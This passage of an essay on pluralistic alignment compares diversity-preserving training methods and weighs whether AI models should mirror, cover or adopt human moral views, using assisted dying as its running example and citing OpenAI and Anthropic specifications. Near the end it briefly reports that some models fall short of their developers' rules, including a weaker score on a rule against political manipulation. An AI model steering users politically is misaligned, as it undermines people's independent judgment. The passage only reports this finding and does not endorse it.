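| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, came first in every column, but FlowRL always beat PPO and GRPO. The reward-maximising methods' results differed more from one another than FlowRL's did from DAPO's. Details of the algorithms evidently mattered a great deal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking variety.

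The score also can't reward variety, because eight copies of the best reply would get the highest possible average, and any probability given to a lower-scoring reply lowers that average. FlowRL matches the reward rather than public opinion, so the experiment doesn't test the methods that use human answers or a chosen mix of views.

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues took 500 high-scoring replies to each of several moral and mathematical problems and mapped them by similarity of meaning. The mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while the moral replies mostly formed one. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. The paper summarises six replies, and all of them list the pros and cons of each choice, then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately.

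The agreement on that dilemma may be reasonable, since few people would defend deceiving readers for personal gain. It also reflects the scoring criteria, which reward considering everyone affected and offering practical advice. These criteria favour a careful survey followed by a compromise, so one template can satisfy most of them. Because language models wrote the replies, the map would leave out any good answer that models rarely produce.

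A rubric for assisted dying could give points for discussing the patient's wishes, the risk of pressure on disabled people and the role of doctors. Two replies that met every criterion could get the same score even if one supported legalization and the other opposed it. The replies would have similar embeddings, and nobody could tell from their scores how many people hold each view. Because the scores are equal, ordinary tuning would not change the balance in a model that began with a 98/2 split between the two positions.

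The conference version of the study, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, concludes more narrowly that the results do not mean that diversity is unimportant. It recommends that developers check whether a particular scoring system rewards several kinds of answer before choosing a method to preserve them.

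## Whether a model should mirror human moral disagreement

Several training methods could move the hypothetical tuned model's answers on assisted dying from 98/2 back towards the public's 60/40. Whether developers should want that is a separate question. Sorensen and colleagues think AI systems should reflect the variety of human values, which they consider desirable in human societies. But a model could reflect that variety by covering every view, by adopting a particular view on request, or by matching the public's split, and an argument for one of these may not support another.

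### One adviser for millions of people

The argument from influence has three premises:

1. Very many people put the same questions to a handful of models.
2. Some of those people adopt the answer they get.
3. A narrow model pushes them all the same way, so its effects add up, whereas the leanings of thousands of human advisers partly cancel out.

If all three are true, a narrow model can change what a society thinks without anyone choosing that result. Suppose one person in ten adopts whatever the assistant answers on assisted dying, and these people initially have the same split of opinions as everyone else. If the tuned model favors assisted dying in 98 percent of its answers, public support rises from 60 percent to 63.8 percent (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 98). If the model's answers instead match the public's 60/40 split, support stays at 60 percent.

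The one-in-ten figure is invented, but there is evidence for the second premise. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which a model's effect on voters reached two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's margin in that year's popular vote. Uniform judgments can also harm individuals. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If one employer's software wrongly marks down a job applicant, the applicant can normally apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer uses the same software.

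The best reply is that people sometimes ought to change their minds, which is why the Center rejects a rule that AI should never persuade anyone. Someone who wrongly believes that a bill would let doctors end lives without consent should change their mind after learning what it contains. Preserving the current split isn't neutral either. A model that matched American opinion in the 1950s would have opposed interracial marriage in most of its replies.

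The argument also doesn't specifically support proportional answers. A model that explained both sides to every user without giving a verdict would avoid pushing users in one direction too, provided it made both cases equally well.

### Who may settle a contested question

Reasonable people disagree about assisted dying. Settling such a question for everybody requires an authority that the people affected accept, and a technology company doesn't have it. The company should therefore not train its model to give everyone the company's own answer. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (2026) uses similar reasoning about which instructions the company's models should obey. It says that if the models decided which to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

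However, a developer who wants to match the public also has to make contested choices, including which public to match. Suppose support for assisted dying is 60 percent in one country and 20 percent in another of the same size. The model could answer 60/40 in the first and 20/80 in the second, or give the combined 40/60 in both, and no opinion poll can show which is right. The developer also decides how to word the question and which questions count as contested. Developers' lack of authority to make such choices is therefore a problem for every design, including a proportional one.

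In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) concludes that value alignment is a problem of governance that engineering alone can't solve. The paper borrows a framework from economics in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a manager does for shareholders. An AI system has many principals, including its developer, its users and other people its answers affect. It could be fully transparent and meet its specification perfectly, yet still serve one group to the detriment of the rest. LaCroix wants institutions to keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks, and to give affected communities a way to contest the answer.

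In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should align a system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. Agreement on such norms is easier to imagine, since people who disagree about assisted dying might well agree on how a nurse should respond when a patient raises the subject.

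OpenAI has taken a step towards consulting the public. It showed people prompts for which the ideal reply may be subjective, each with four candidate replies, three of which reflected different realistic opinions about how best to answer. The participants ranked the replies and explained their rankings, and OpenAI compared the results with its own principles. This let outsiders express their views, but OpenAI had selected the prompts and replies beforehand, and ranking replies gives people much less power than LaCroix has in mind, which includes being able to contest a decision.

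### What disagreement can teach

When informed people go on disagreeing about a case, there are probably serious considerations on both sides. A confident verdict hides this, so readers may think the case is easier than it is. Sorensen and colleagues similarly object that fitting a model to the average preference treats differences between people as noise, when they may be a signal. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term *perspectival homogenization* for the unjustified suppression of disagreement during a system's development, which they regard as both an ethical risk and a risk to knowledge.

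Some disagreement comes from careless or mistaken ratings, and people learn little from it. Мodels also convey little about disagreement when they give each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it. "Yes" is the likelier reply whether the public is split 60/40 or 98/2, so a user who reads a single "yes" can't tell a divided public from a nearly unanimous one. A reply that gives the split and explains what the 40 percent fear would tell the user far more. The value of disagreement is therefore a reason to describe it within each reply.

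### Popular views and right ones

The most basic objection to mirroring is that a common view can be wrong. Moral advice should depend on the reasons for and against an act, so matching how often people hold each view can't make a model's advice good.

Mirroring differs from voting, although a defender might argue that both are fair procedures for questions that nobody can settle. A country votes on assisted dying because it needs a single law. Private conversations don't require a collective decision, and a person who asks for advice hasn't agreed to let strangers' opinions determine it.

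Matching public opinion is also poor evidence that a model can reason about morality. If 60 percent of people answer "yes" to a question, a program that ignored the question and printed "yes" 60 percent of the time would match the public perfectly. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities described what better evidence would require. One obstacle to getting it is that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context. Another is moral pluralism, which they say requires a new standard for AI used worldwide. They propose tests that try to disprove a model's apparent competence as well as tests that try to confirm it.

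UAB, the university of one of the co-authors, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. The public would need to know how and why the model reached its answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (*Beyond Verdicts*, 2026) similarly object that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

### Cruelty, error and chance

Suppose that 57 percent of people support assisted dying, 38 percent oppose it, and 5 percent think the state should end the lives of severely disabled people without asking them. A model that expressed each opinion in proportion to its support would give the last one in 50,000 of every million replies to the question. Filtering out unreasonable answers first, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, would leave a 60/40 split between support and opposition.

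The repair works, but the model no longer simply mirrors human opinion, because somebody has decided which opinion to remove. This brings back a milder form of the question of who has the authority to decide. Very few people would object if a company kept its model from recommending killing without consent, but many would object if it removed the 38 percent.

Some narrowing only removes error and abuse. For example, a base model might answer yes to a question 45 percent of the time, answer no 45 percent of the time, and produce insults or nonsense the other 10 percent. The entropy of its answers is 1.37 bits. Removing the insults and nonsense leaves a 50/50 split with an entropy of 1 bit, and that loss of 0.37 bits is harmless. But quality control doesn't justify moving from 50/50 to 98/2, which removes another 0.86 bits.

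Leaving out the minority's answer can be justified as removing an error only if the question has a correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. Neither "yes" nor "no" meets that standard on assisted dying.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that chance would decide which advice a person gets. A model can reflect the spread of human opinion only across many replies, and a person seeking advice usually reads one. If two patients in identical circumstances consult a model that gives one answer 60 percent of the time and the opposite answer 40 percent of the time, they get different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With the tuned model, the figure is about 4 percent.

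Human advisers also disagree. Two doctors may give a patient different advice, but each doctor's advice normally follows from reasons the patient can question. A model that picks its stance at random can argue well for either answer, but that argument played no part in its choice. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

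These objections mostly concern distributional pluralism:

| Objection | Matching the public | Covering the reasonable views | Adopting a view on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common view may be wrong | Strong, because frequency determines the answer | Weaker, because the reply need not endorse any view | Weak, because the user chooses the view |
| Cruel views would appear | Strong, unless the developer filters them out | Weaker, because a reply can report a view without asserting it | Strong if the user asks for a cruel view |
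| Advice would depend on chance | Strong | Weak, because every reader can see the same range | Weak, because the request determines the view |
| Some narrowing removes errors | Strong, because people's errors have frequencies too | Weak, because the definition leaves out unreasonable answers | Weak, because a model can keep the ability without using it by default |

Overton pluralism can also create false balance, and steerable pluralism relies on users to request perspectives they may never have heard of. How much these problems matter depends on what the model is used for.

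### Advice, polls and summaries

Suppose a man tells a model that his mother is dying of cancer, wants help to end her life and has asked for his support, and he asks what he should do. A verdict drawn at random in proportion to public opinion would not help him. The advice should depend on the facts, such as whether his mother has asked steadily for months or asked for the first time last night, in severe pain.

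Vishwarupe and colleagues describe three things a model should do in conversation: make clear when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out when the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only for a principled reason, such as a new fact, and not because the user insists. They base this on a tradition in political philosophy that they trace through Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later work of John Rawls. As they read this tradition, pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible in each conversation. They recognise that people will dispute which reasons count as principled.

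A list of considerations may not help the man decide. If he asks for a recommendation, a model could give one and say how others would disagree. But if it gave every family the same recommendation, whatever their circumstances, the argument from influence would apply again. If he is Catholic and asks what his church teaches, he needs steerable pluralism, and public opinion is irrelevant.

**A simulated opinion poll.** A researcher who wants to try out a survey on a model needs the random variation that makes proportional answers so unsuitable as advice. For example, the trial may help decide how many real people to interview. For a 95 percent margin of error m on a yes/no question, the number needed is

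n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the share who say yes. Suppose the researcher wants a margin of 3 percentage points. The tuned model's answers put p at 0.98, which gives a sample of 84 people. The public's true share of 0.60 requires about 1,025. With only 84 real respondents, the margin would be more than 10 points.

When a researcher uses a model to simulate a population's opinions, removing the cruel ones would defeat the purpose. If 5 percent of the population hold a cruel opinion, a simulation that leaves it out misrepresents that population. The researcher also chooses the population, which mostly settles whose opinions the model should mirror. An assistant would not have to mirror those opinions by default, since the researcher could use a separate model or a special prompt.

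When newspaper readers ask for a summary of the arguments over an assisted-dying bill, every summary should contain the main positions, so the standard is Overton pluralism. A service that gave one reader in three a summary without the opponents' arguments would be faulty, even if the omissions averaged out across all its readers. A summary can add that 60 percent of the public support the bill, and it can report an extreme opinion as something a small group believes.

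How much space each side deserves is harder to decide. In its October 2025 rules for ChatGPT's models, OpenAI (2025) asked them to give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. These can conflict, since a claim about how often safeguards fail abroad could be unpopular and well supported. But it isn't clear what would count as evidence on the underlying moral question. If a campaigner instead asks for a summary of only the opponents' case, a model with steerable pluralism would provide it.

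### What developers say they want

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version, from October 2025, includes the question "Should euthanasia be legal?", which is almost the same as the running example. OpenAI said the model should generally answer by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide is ever justified, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. It should also generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks, but it must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving viewpoints out. OpenAI acknowledged that this neutrality may be controversial because it extends to some things that people consider morally wrong.

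In one example from that version, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. The model's reply, which OpenAI approves, is to say it is flipping an imaginary coin and announce the result. The answer is a random draw, but the user knows this and won't mistake it for advice.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can still take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. The model should also avoid telling people what they seem to want to hear.

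Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". This warning is close to the argument from influence, with the model itself as the source of the influence.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep moral and political divides. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. It also says that this does not excuse false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character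 and virtue.

Both companies therefore aim for something close to Overton pluralism by default, and OpenAI explicitly adds steerable pluralism on request. Neither asks its model to give each verdict as often as the public would. A model that answered the euthanasia question with a bare "yes" would fail OpenAI's 2025 standard whether it did so 98 percent of the time or 60 percent.

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's rules, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the documents differ. OpenAI's models tended to do relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse on the rule against political manipulation. These models are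 now old, but OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current ones "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reports.

Even if models followed their companies' rules perfectly, the companies would still decide which moral questions are open. Few people would dispute OpenAI's decision to treat slavery as settled and euthanasia as contested. Eating meat and smacking children are harder to classify, and a company that reclassifies such a question changes the reply for everyone who asks it.
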